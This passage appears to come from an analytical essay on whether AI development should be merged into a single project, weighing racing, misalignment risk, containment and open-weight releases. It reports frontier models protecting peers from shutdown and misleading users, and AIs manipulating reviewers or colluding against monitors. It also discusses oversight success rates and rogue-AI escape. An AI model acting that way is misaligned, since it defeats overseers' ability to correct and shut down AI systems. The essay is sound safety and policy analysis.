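The company does make some promises that depend on its competitive position, all about AI that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to at least match them, again delaying if it has to.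 It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't promise to.

This matches the formula, in which a leader can put more into safety when it is further ahead. It is better evidence than the experiments because it comes from people who build frontier AI and concerns decisions they expect to make. But it is evidence about plans, and a company that drops an inconvenient promise has an obvious motive to blame its competitors. The blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for abandoning several commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous.

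Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers have to make a case that their systems are safe and whether each case is good enough, using similar standards across countries. It does not conclude that developers should merge.

### Races to the top

Competition can also improve safety. Forethought mentions that developers might look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A single project would face none of this pressure.

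Developers appear to learn from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that some of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. GovAI adds that such company policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A voluntary measure at one company can therefore become a requirement for everyone, which is roughly the opposite of a race to the bottom.

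But a developer can copy a rival's paperwork quickly, and the race to the bottom is about safety measures that take a lot of time. In its policy, for example, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. The company does not promise to delay a model to do so.

Customers also give developers little reason to take the expensive measures. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, because a leak would hurt the bank. It has little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance that humanity loses control of AI, since nearly all the benefit goes to other people, and it can't easily check whether the chance is lower. So races to the top probably work best for ordinary reliability and for precautions that outsiders can see, and worst for the dangers that make people want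 a single project. Forethought leaves open which of the two races is stronger overall, and the evidence doesn't settle it.

### One Western project would still have a rival

If the American companies merged, they would still be racing China's developers. Whether that race would be calmer would depend partly on how far ahead the merged project was. The project could combine the companies' chips to build a larger lead, which would then allow it to go more slowly.

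Forethought gives several reasons why a single Western project might not ease the race with China, and tentatively guesses that it would make the race more intense. China could respond by merging its own developers, perhaps faster and more efficiently than the United States. A government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and fewer competing teams might have fewer new ideas. China might try harder to steal the model or even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if the United States had created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it politically difficult to slow down, however far ahead they were.

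In the model, greater enmity could cancel the benefit of merging developers. Ten developers, six American and four Chinese, with large differences in skill, public information and an enmity of 0.5, face a 65 percent risk of disaster. Merging the Americans leaves five teams and lowers the risk to 45 percent if nothing else changes. If the merger turns a commercial race into a national one and enmity rises to 1, the risk is 67 percent, slightly higher than before the merger.

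If China then merged its developers too, leaving two teams, the risk would be 42 percent even at maximum enmity. The effect of merging therefore depends heavily on how much the remaining rivals fear each other, which nobody knows how to measure, so the model doesn't show that merging backfires. The calculation also leaves out the extra lead from combining chips, which would lower the risk.

Researchers disagree about how much of a race with China there is now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They fear that an American push to get there first would provoke such a race and lead to lower safety standards and weaker regulation. If they are right, a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project could create much of the danger its supporters hope to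 avoid. An international project that included China would not have this problem but would be much harder to set up.

Forethought points out that some racing could also continue inside a single project. Two teams might compete to have their design chosen, and each might play down the problems with its own. This seems a smaller worry than a race between companies. The losing team would still share in the project's success, so there would be little hostility between the teams, and a director could give both the same safety rules. But some of the problem would return if the director set the teams against each other to speed up the work.

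### If defense keeps pace

Strong defense does little to stop companies from racing for customers. A company that releases its model three months late can lose business even if hospitals and power stations are well protected, so the pressure to cut corners on safety remains.

The race between states should become less intense, because coming second is a setback a state can survive if the winner can't disarm it. In the model, enmity falls and the leader can take more safety precautions. But this only helps if governments believe the winner couldn't disarm them. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that fear of a nuclear first strike can make a state quick to act in a crisis, even when the fear is unjustified.

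The other change is to the model's assumption that nobody can contain the winner's AI if it goes wrong, and that every accident therefore ruins everyone. Bova and colleagues note that the disaster could be milder, such as lasting damage to important infrastructure from which society eventually recovers, but for the model to apply, all the developers would still have to lose everything they hoped to gain. If other AI systems and institutions could stop some of these accidents, carelessness would lead to catastrophe less often, and the argument for a single project would weaken.

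The argument from competition might weaken less than one would expect if others can stop some accidents. In the earlier example, with a capability lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster was 60 percent. If others can stop half of all accidents and the developers behave as before, the risk falls to 30 percent. But if a stopped accident does the developers no harm, the second team becomes more willing to gamble. The leader then has to cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, the level at which its rival can't overtake it even by dropping all precautions, and the risk falls only to 40 percent. The developers would keep their old level of safety if a stopped accident hurt them as much as a disaster. Heavy liability for stopped accidents would bring the harm to them closer to that level, and governments could impose it on several competing companies.

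## The number of developers and the chance that one builds a misaligned AI

A developer that never cuts corners could still build a misaligned AI by mistake, since nobody knows how to rule this out. The more developers there are, the more likely at least one of them is to make that mistake. Aaron Scher, who also thinks destroyers would beat protectors with similar resources, gave this as a reason to have fewer projects when he replied to Hadshar and Davidson on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Both of them answered him.

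Scher borrows Bostrom's urn and fills it with AI systems. Some of the balls are aligned AIs, others are misaligned, and each project that builds AGI draws one. Better alignment research increases the share of good balls. His argument goes like this:

1. Every project that builds AGI has some chance of building a misaligned one.
2. These chances are at least partly independent, so each extra project adds risk.
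3. One misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe even if all the others are aligned.
4. So the world should have as few projects as possible.

Racing would make a mistake more likely at each developer, but the argument doesn't depend on racing. It also doesn't depend on developers disagreeing about which risks are worth taking, so it is separate from the problem of one developer releasing a model that the others would hold back.

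### How the risk adds up

Suppose N developers each have an independent chance p of building a misaligned AI. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Scher mentions 5 percent as an example of a misalignment risk. If each developer has that chance of building a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does is 22.6 percent with five developers and 40 percent with ten, roughly today's number. Merging the six American developers into a national project would leave five developers in the world and lower the chance to 22.6 percent, so most of the risk that Scher wants to avoid would remain.

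Nobody knows the real value of p. Hadshar and Davidson put the overall chance of doom from misalignment below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates.

The risk in the formula grows with each model trained, and a single project can train many. If it trained five generations of models, each with a separate 5 percent risk, it would face the same 22.6 percent risk as five developers that trained one each. Five developers that trained five generations each would face 72 percent. Merging helps most if the merged project also trains fewer risky models. Scher likewise wants the project to inspect each AI carefully, use any aligned ones for alignment research, and train no more until it is confident about the next one, though a merger alone wouldn't make developers that patient.

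### Developers that make the same mistake

Scher says only that the developers' chances of building a misaligned AI are "somewhat independent." Frontier developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that their training data overlap heavily and that they may increasingly train models on text written by other models. A flaw in one company's AI could therefore also appear in other companies' AIs.

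Software engineers ran into a similar problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, assuming the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, they ran the separately written programs on a million random test cases, and the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason was that different programmers misread the instructions in the same way.

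AI models also make many of the same mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which summarizes the results, programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs.

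The same thing happens with ordinary test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. That pair was extreme, but more accurate models generally had more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and question difficulty explained little of it.

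None of these studies measured whether different companies' models develop the same unwanted goals. Two models can make the same mistakes in geometry and still have different goals. But if a common training method produces unwanted goals at one company, it will probably produce them at others.

Shared flaws weaken the second premise. If all the risk came from one flaw that every developer shared, five developers would have the same 5 percent chance of disaster as one, and merging them would not reduce it. But shared flaws also weaken the case for competition, because if every company's AI goes wrong together, none is left to contain the others.

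### One misaligned AI among many

The third premise depends on Scher's view that attack beats defense. If someone builds an aligned AI and someone else builds a misaligned one three months later, he doesn't think the aligned AI's head start would help much.

He adds a few reasons to those already described. One is that people who want to do harm often succeed. For example, assassins have killed 8 percent of US presidents. But none of those assassins took over the country, which is closer to what a misaligned AI would have to do. His objection to the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the idea that aligned AIs can keep their share of influence by copying whatever a misaligned one does to gain it, is stronger. If the misaligned AI releases a virus, it wouldn't help the aligned AIs to release one too, because the virus kills people and doesn't harm computers.

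In another discussion, Scher imagines superintelligent AI compressing a hundred years of technological progress into five. He expects this to produce many lethal technologies, and thinks it would be very optimistic to assume that aligned AIs could defend against every one. For example, if defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each of ten technologies, they would stop all ten only 35 percent of the time. It's unclear how many such technologies there are, or whether defenses against one would help against others.

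Scher accepts that killing everyone with current technology would be hard, but he thinks extortion might be enough to gain control. He also accepts that some defenses would work. Most of these, such as a global treaty or destroying computing infrastructure, amount to controlling who can build advanced AI.

Hadshar is more worried about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Those systems might detect it in their networks, fix the flaws it uses, or help people shut it down. If c is the probability that other AI systems and institutions stop a misaligned AI before the harm becomes irreversible, the chance of a catastrophe becomes 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^N.

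Like the earlier formula, this is only an illustration, with a made-up p and the same c for every developer. The table keeps p at 5 percent, and its last column shows how high c must be for the developers to be as safe as a single project with the same 5 percent risk but no rival to contain its AI.

| Number of developers | No containment | c = 50% | c = 80% | c = 90% | c needed to match a single project |
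|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 49% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 11.9% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 90% |

With five developers and 90 percent containment, the risk is 2.5 percent, half that of the single project. At 50 percent containment, it is more than twice that of the single project. The break-even level of containment is close to 1 − 1/N, because for small risks the total is about N × p × (1 − c), which equals the single project's risk, p, when 1 − c is 1/N. Each extra developer therefore raises the level of containment needed to break even.

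The comparison is a little unfair to the single project, which would have some defenses. It could use older models to watch newer ones, and governments could cut the power to its data centers. If these measures stopped half of its misaligned AIs, its risk would fall to 2.5 percent, and five developers would need about 90 percent containment to match it. They would need the same if the merged project instead made half as many mistakes, perhaps because it had the best safety researchers from all five companies.

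Having many developers helps with containment only to the extent that their AIs go wrong in different ways. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points of risk come from a flaw that would affect every developer at once, and that nobody could contain the result. Then 90 percent containment of the other mistakes gives five developers a total risk of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5, and even perfect containment leaves 2 percent. If 4 of the 5 points come from a shared flaw, 90 percent containment of the rest gives a total of 4.5 percent, only slightly below the single project's 5 percent.

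### What is known about containment

Nobody has measured c, but some research suggests what might raise or lower it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studies how well weaker AIs can supervise stronger ones in four games, including one in which the stronger system tries to hide a flaw in computer code and another in which the two sides debate. The paper then calculates how well a chain of supervisors would do, in which people or trusted AIs check a slightly stronger system, which then helps to check the next.

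The final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the weakest supervisor. Elo is a measure of playing strength from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage scores about 91 percent. Oversight succeeded 52 percent of the time in the debate game and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three, and less often against stronger systems.

These results are all well below the 80 percent that five developers would need, but they aren't estimates of c. A rival company's AI could be about as strong as the misaligned one and have help from the police and from whoever runs the data centers. But oversight usually takes place inside a company that can inspect its own system, while a rival might not learn that anything was wrong until the AI had escaped.

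An AI that is far ahead of all the others would be hard for them to stop, so it helps if the leading developers are close together. But close races also tempt developers to take risks, so the same conditions may increase both c and p.

Another worry is that AIs won't check each other properly even when they can. *Great Models Think Alike* warns that models tend to favor similar models when judging them, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike just as people come to rely on AI for oversight. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that a shared tool can compromise several supposedly separate systems at once, and that a capable AI may learn to manipulate its reviewers. It concludes that using different AIs to check each other reduces risk but doesn't prove that a system is trustworthy. That seems right, and with such checks a catastrophe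 would require more things to go wrong.

The AIs might also side with each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested eight models from six American and Chinese developers. All eight sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. Some misled their users or interfered with the shutdown. They did so even for models they recognized as uncooperative, and more often for cooperative ones, at rates as high as 99 percent.

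This is a problem for containment, which may require one AI to help shut down another. But protecting another model in a test is far less extreme than joining its attempt to take over the world. The reasons for the behavior are also unclear. Fortune (2026) mentions that the models may be imitating how people protect each other, which they learned from human writing. If so, developers might be able to train the behavior away, but all of them would need to do it.

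Economists' findings about when companies collude may also apply to AIs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that collusion is easier among a few actors that deal with each other repeatedly and can watch what the others do. A handful of frontier models that work together every day would fit this description. This is some reason to prefer ten developers to two, the opposite of what the urn argument recommends, but governments could also make collusion harder by limiting contact between monitoring AIs and the AIs they monitor.

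Institutions may also be slow to respond. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organization RAND, participants played senior national security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack was a key need, because the international response depended on it. Defenders also have to obey the law, which a rogue AI can ignore. A security company can protect its customers' computers, for example, but usually can't break into someone else's to delete a rogue AI.

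The last-resort options for stopping a rogue AI are poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three for an AI that had already spread around the world: a specialized AI to hunt it down, a global internet shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Each might fail, and each could itself do a lot of damage. So most containment would have to happen before the AI had spread.

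Given this evidence, 90 percent containment looks optimistic for AI much more capable than today's. That figure is more plausible for an AI only about as capable as its rivals, if those rivals don't share its flaw.

### How one careful developer could help the rest

Davidson answers the urn argument, which assumes that one bad project can ruin everything, by arguing that a good one might save everything. A responsible developer could find an alignment method that works for much more capable AI and share it. It could produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training makes AIs seek power, and so get every other developer and government to take the problem more seriously. Or it could show that safe development is commercially viable, which would leave other developers with fewer excuses for neglecting safety.

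If only one developer needs to solve alignment, having more projects improves the odds. Suppose that each developer has a 40 percent chance of solving it. A single project would probably fail, but there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one of five independent developers succeeded. Davidson similarly would rather have five projects of which two have solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. Hadshar also points out that more projects means more attempts at alignment, and she doubts that going from one project to two or three is bad overall.

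Scher agrees that a shared solution would help. If one happens, he gives it a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for evidence of danger and 20 percent for better safety practices. But he doubts that a company would share a valuable method with its competitors. When he wrote, he saw companies publishing very little research that was useful for their products. He expects evidence of danger to be murky. Even if it persuaded the leading developers to stop, he thinks others would catch up within one to three years.

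Davidson suggests that a company could profit from proving its AI was aligned, because customers would benefit from an AI that didn't work against them. Scher thinks fewer than 500 people, and possibly nobody, could check such a proof. Davidson answers that everyone else could rely on a regulator or a government AI institute, as people already do with other technical safety claims.

Developers have since published some practical alignment methods. In 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Competitors can use what Anthropic published, which is some evidence against Scher's pessimism.

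Trade secrets remain a problem. In *Labs' unpublishable alignment science* (2026), Daniel Tan, who writes about AI alignment, guesses that AI companies have findings they can never publish because doing so would reveal too much about how they train their models. Outsiders can't tell how many such findings there are. A single project would avoid the problem because it would have no competitors to hide them from. But a government could also require companies to share important safety methods, and pay them for it, without merging them.

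A developer with a solution would have to share it before another developer built a misaligned AI that nobody could stop. Davidson thinks one good project matters more than one bad one at current levels of capability and for the next few years. He concedes this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that would end the world. So his reply also depends on the balance between attack and defense, though he expects more time before that balance becomes a problem.

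### Stealing the weights

Scher uses similar arithmetic for theft. He supposes that hackers have a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights of a single project. With three projects, they might have to split their efforts, so he lowers the chance for each project to 33 percent, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds is still 70 percent. He calls the numbers made up. He expects several projects to be worse because some companies will care less about security than others, and the thieves can pick the weakest.

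Three projects would be as secure as his single project if the chance of theft from each were about 21 percent. That may be possible, since Hadshar expects the US government could protect between two and five projects to a high standard. A single project could be easier to infiltrate if it were much bigger, for example if it had 1,000 employees and each of the three companies had 100. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from overall, but might attract earlier and more determined attacks. They don't know which effect is larger.

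The number of developers also affects what would happen after a theft. A thief who stole from a single project would have a model that only one other organization had. If there were several developers, more defenders would already have AI of the same quality. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, the thief's advantage would last several months rather than permanently.

Strong defense against human attackers therefore weakens the argument from theft, but not the urn argument.

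### The kind of offense advantage the urn argument needs

The urn argument depends on the claim that one misaligned AI could beat the rest of civilization, including all the other AI systems. It would hold even if terrorists could never beat their defenders and no state could disarm another, as long as the other AIs were too weak to contain a misaligned one, or helped it. If they could reliably contain it, the argument would fail, and having several developers would be safer than having one.

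Because containment is so uncertain, reducing p is valuable however many developers there are. If safety rules cut each developer's chance of a mistake from 5 percent to 1 percent, five developers with no containment would have about the same total risk as Scher's single project, but a reduction that large is a lot to ask of a regulator. If the rules only halved the chance of a mistake, 60 percent containment would be enough to bring the total risk down to about the same level.

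## Release decisions that any one developer can take alone

An AI can do exactly what its developer intended and still cause harm, for instance if the developer makes it available to people who use it to hack hospitals. Developers often disagree about whether releasing a particular model would do more good than harm, and none of them needs the others' permission. This leads to another argument for a single project:

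1. Several developers are able to release a similar model.
2. Each judges whether the release would be good for the world, and some judge wrongly.
3. One developer is enough to release the model, and the others can't undo it.
4. So harmful releases happen more often than they would if only one body could decide.
5. So a single project should make the decision.

The first four steps are well supported, but the fifth doesn't follow from them, because giving one party the decision is not the only alternative to letting everyone act alone.

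### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that a harmful act is more likely when any one of several well-meaning actors can do it alone, because the actor who most overestimates its value will go ahead. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

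The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and that estimate is often too high. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that everyone else at the auction may think the winner paid too much.

The argument applies even if every actor is unselfish and unbiased. Each actor wants to go ahead only if the act would be good for everyone, and is as likely to underestimate its value as to overestimate it. The underestimates have no effect, because an actor who wrongly holds back can't stop the others.

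This differs from the urn argument, in which each developer adds a new risk by building its own AI. Here the developers are all considering much the same act, and the risk comes from their disagreement about it. If they always agreed, adding more developers would not change the risk.

### One decider, five deciders and a vote

Suppose releasing a model has a true value of −1, meaning it would do more harm than good. Five developers each estimate this value, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer releases the model if its own estimate is above zero.

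A developer releases the model only if the developer's error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 15.9 percent. If p is 15.9 percent and N is 5, the formula from the urn argument, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives a 57.8 percent chance that at least one of the five developers releases the model. In general, p is 1 − F(−V), where V is the true value and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x.

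If the five developers vote instead, the release goes ahead only when at least three of them make a large enough mistake. The chance of that is 3.1 percent.

The table also includes a good release, with a true value of +1, because a rule that stops every release would prevent all the harmful ones.

| Who decides | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 15.9% | 15.9% |
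| Any one of five can release | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| Majority of five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Five average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Replacing five independent developers with a single project would cut harmful releases by almost three quarters. But a majority vote among the five would cut them much further, and would also block fewer good releases than the single project. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for joint decisions than for a single owner.

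Bostrom and colleagues make a similar comparison with a deliberately silly rule, under which only the tallest person able to act may decide whether to do so. The rule removes the group's bias toward acting, but offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment. A single project has the same weakness. Its senior staff could vote, but they would have seen the same tests and would answer to the same director, so they would probably make similar errors.

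Separate developers can share errors too. If half the variance of each developer's error is common to all five, the chance that someone makes the harmful release falls to about 41 percent, but the chance that a majority approves it rises to about 11 percent. A majority vote is still better than a single decider, but by much less.

A shared interest in releasing would damage the vote more. Suppose each developer expects to profit from the release and so approves it whenever its estimate is above −0.5 rather than above zero. A majority then approves the harmful release 17.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single disinterested decision-maker would. The companies that would profit are therefore not the best choice of voters.

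### Remedies that don't require a merger

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that well-meaning actors follow a *principle of conformity* by becoming less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for developers to share information before any of them acts. If they disagree only because they ran different tests, exchanging the results may resolve the disagreement. Averaging their estimates gives the lowest error rates in the table. But people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and the information can itself be dangerous to share. For example, a company can't easily prove that a model is good at hacking without showing others some of the attacks.

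Developers could also discount their own estimates. An experienced bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth, because winning would suggest that the estimate was too high. Similarly, a developer about to release a model that no one else would should ask why it is the only one. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each actor should be if the true values of possible acts also follow a normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four.

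If four developers use that threshold, the chance that one of them makes a harmful release with a value of −1 falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, and they miss a good release with a value of +1 only 6 percent of the time. Rivals could follow the rule without talking to each other, though they would need a rough idea of how many others could make the same release. But if one of the four ignores the rule and acts on its raw estimate, the chance of the harmful release rises to 21 percent.

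Under the other remedies, actors keep their own opinions but don't act on them alone. They can defer to a law or an existing institution, or create a new procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they stopped research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Actors can also hold a vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine one and act only if they think a majority would approve.

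Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the result may be skewed toward acting, because some who thought the act was a bad idea will never have developed the ability. The act may also affect millions of people who have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be fair to exclude an actor who wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, but excluding a developer from a vote doesn't stop it from releasing its model. Stopping it requires a binding decision, for instance through a rule that developers need a license to release certain models.

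### When a single veto blocks a good release

Bostrom and colleagues see the same curse in reverse when any member can veto a decision, because the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone. They compare the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, to a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay.

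In the table, giving each of five members a veto blocks 57.8 percent of the good releases. An international body that required unanimous consent before anyone could publish a model might therefore do a lot of damage and still look responsible, because nobody would see which attacks defenders could have prevented with the model.

Publishing model weights has benefits. Open models often cost less than closed ones, and companies can adapt them to find flaws in their own software. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used an earlier open model from Z.ai to strengthen its systems after an OpenAI model broke into them in 2026. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent an extreme concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's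 GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). A single project would be a particularly bad judge of that benefit, because it would be judging whether its own power should be limited.

The whole argument also faces a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. If he had followed the principle of conformity, he would probably have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since many people who acted alone brought about what we now consider progress. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, starts from this admission.

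Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. They also suggest that people in the past often deferred too much, so a push toward acting alone may have brought them closer to the right level of deference. For Ellsberg's case, they propose including outsiders in the imaginary vote, many of whom might have wanted to see the papers.

These replies are reasonable, but they make the principle much harder to apply, because the answer can depend on who gets an imaginary vote. The historical objection seems weaker for acts that nobody can undo, such as Austin's release of the rabbits, than for new scientific theories, which can be corrected if they are wrong.

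### Publishing weights is irreversible

Any one developer can decide alone to publish a model's weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen requests for help with hacking or biological weapons, close accounts, and withdraw the model if it proves too dangerous. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this with their copies. Those people can also retrain the model to comply with harmful requests, which researchers have found surprisingly easy.

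The curse is milder for acts that people can undo, so it makes sense to begin with a reversible step. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had let the model practice finding security flaws, and that the model became so good at it that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, then published the weights under a license that allows almost any use.

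Others disagreed about whether releasing GLM-5.3 was wise. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that it could also help defenders. Anthropic had restricted its own Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders earlier in the year. The head of the web hosting company Vercel, whose engineers had tried GLM-5.3, expected it to be a boon for defensive security.

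So informed people disagreed about whether the release was good or bad on balance, as they do in the model. But this isn't a pure case of the curse, because Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and Z.ai had commercial reasons to publish.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took more precautions with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the model through its own apps and servers from October 23, 2026, and published the weights on Hugging Face on November 4. Before that, it tried to make the model worse at hacking.

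In *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed*, the computer scientist Andreas Maier (2026) describes how Moonshot limited the model's hacking skills. Moonshot had noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage where the model practices and is rewarded for success. For the open release, it removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

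It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of these tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent.

The cuts therefore removed only about a tenth of the ability. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By Moonshot's own count, an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent. An attacker who found Kimi too limited could use DeepSeek's model instead, so Moonshot's caution did little to reduce what attackers had available.

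Moonshot's general aim is not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The rule is better than none, but it compares two different kinds of access. Attackers can't freely use the best closed model, because its developer can refuse their requests and close their accounts, so a somewhat less capable open model could still be the most useful hacking tool they can get. The rule also lets Moonshot publish more powerful weights each time an American company releases a better closed model, whether or not defenders are ready.

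Moonshot and Z.ai each took precautions, but each made the final release decision alone. Governments have begun to provide some of the shared information that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. In July 2026, two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability after Moonshot had put the model online but before the planned date for publishing its weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gave everyone some of the same facts about the model but no say in the release decision.

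All three companies behind these open models are Chinese, so a single American project would have had no say in any of the releases. In the simple model, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of ten developers makes a harmful release with a value of −1. Merging the six American developers leaves five decision-makers and lowers the chance to 58 percent. If China merged its developers too, the chance would be 29 percent, almost twice what it would be with a single worldwide decision-maker.

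National laws have the same limitation. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if each country decides for itself, the most permissive country determines the outcome for all of them. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malicious software and on tools that find security flaws. If the final rules cover published weights, one government would decide for all four Chinese developers, which would reduce the number of decision-makers without merging any companies.

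### If defense keeps pace

When defense is strong, more releases do more good than harm. If software companies can fix flaws before attackers make much use of them, an open model that is good at finding flaws may prevent more harm than it causes. In that case, it doesn't matter that any developer can publish the model alone, and the bigger danger is that someone vetoes its release.

Defenders who use the best closed models get some time to prepare before open models catch up. In July 2026, AISI, the British institute that helped test Kimi K3, estimated that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months in the first nine months of 2025. That may be enough time to fix security flaws in a browser, but not in a waterworks.

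The argument for a single project is weaker if defense has the advantage over attack, but it doesn't disappear, because some releases would still be harmful. Releasing a model that could help design a virus might be harmful if vaccines remained slow to produce. Releasing a model with hidden aims might also be harmful, since its developer couldn't shut down the copies on other people's computers.

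A small improvement in defense could make the curse worse. In the model, a very harmful release with a value of −2 has only an 11 percent chance of happening with five developers, because its harm is hard to miss, and the average loss is 0.22. If better defense halves the harm, raising the value to −1, the chance rises to 57.8 percent and the average loss to 0.58. The loss falls again as the value gets closer to zero, and disappears once the release does more good than harm. This assumes that developers' errors stay the same size, but it suggests that the releases most in need of a joint decision are those whose harm is easy to overlook.

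## Gaining the time to slow down at a dangerous threshold

A developer that decides not to release a model can still go on training the next one. Slowing the training itself is harder, because a rival may overtake. Some people therefore want a single project mainly so that somebody will be able to stop:

1. Once AI can do most AI research, it will speed up its own development, and systems could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in about a year.
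2. Safety work is worth most during that period.
3. A developer can slow down then only if no rival would overtake it in the meantime.
4. A single project has no close rival.
5. So there should be a single project.

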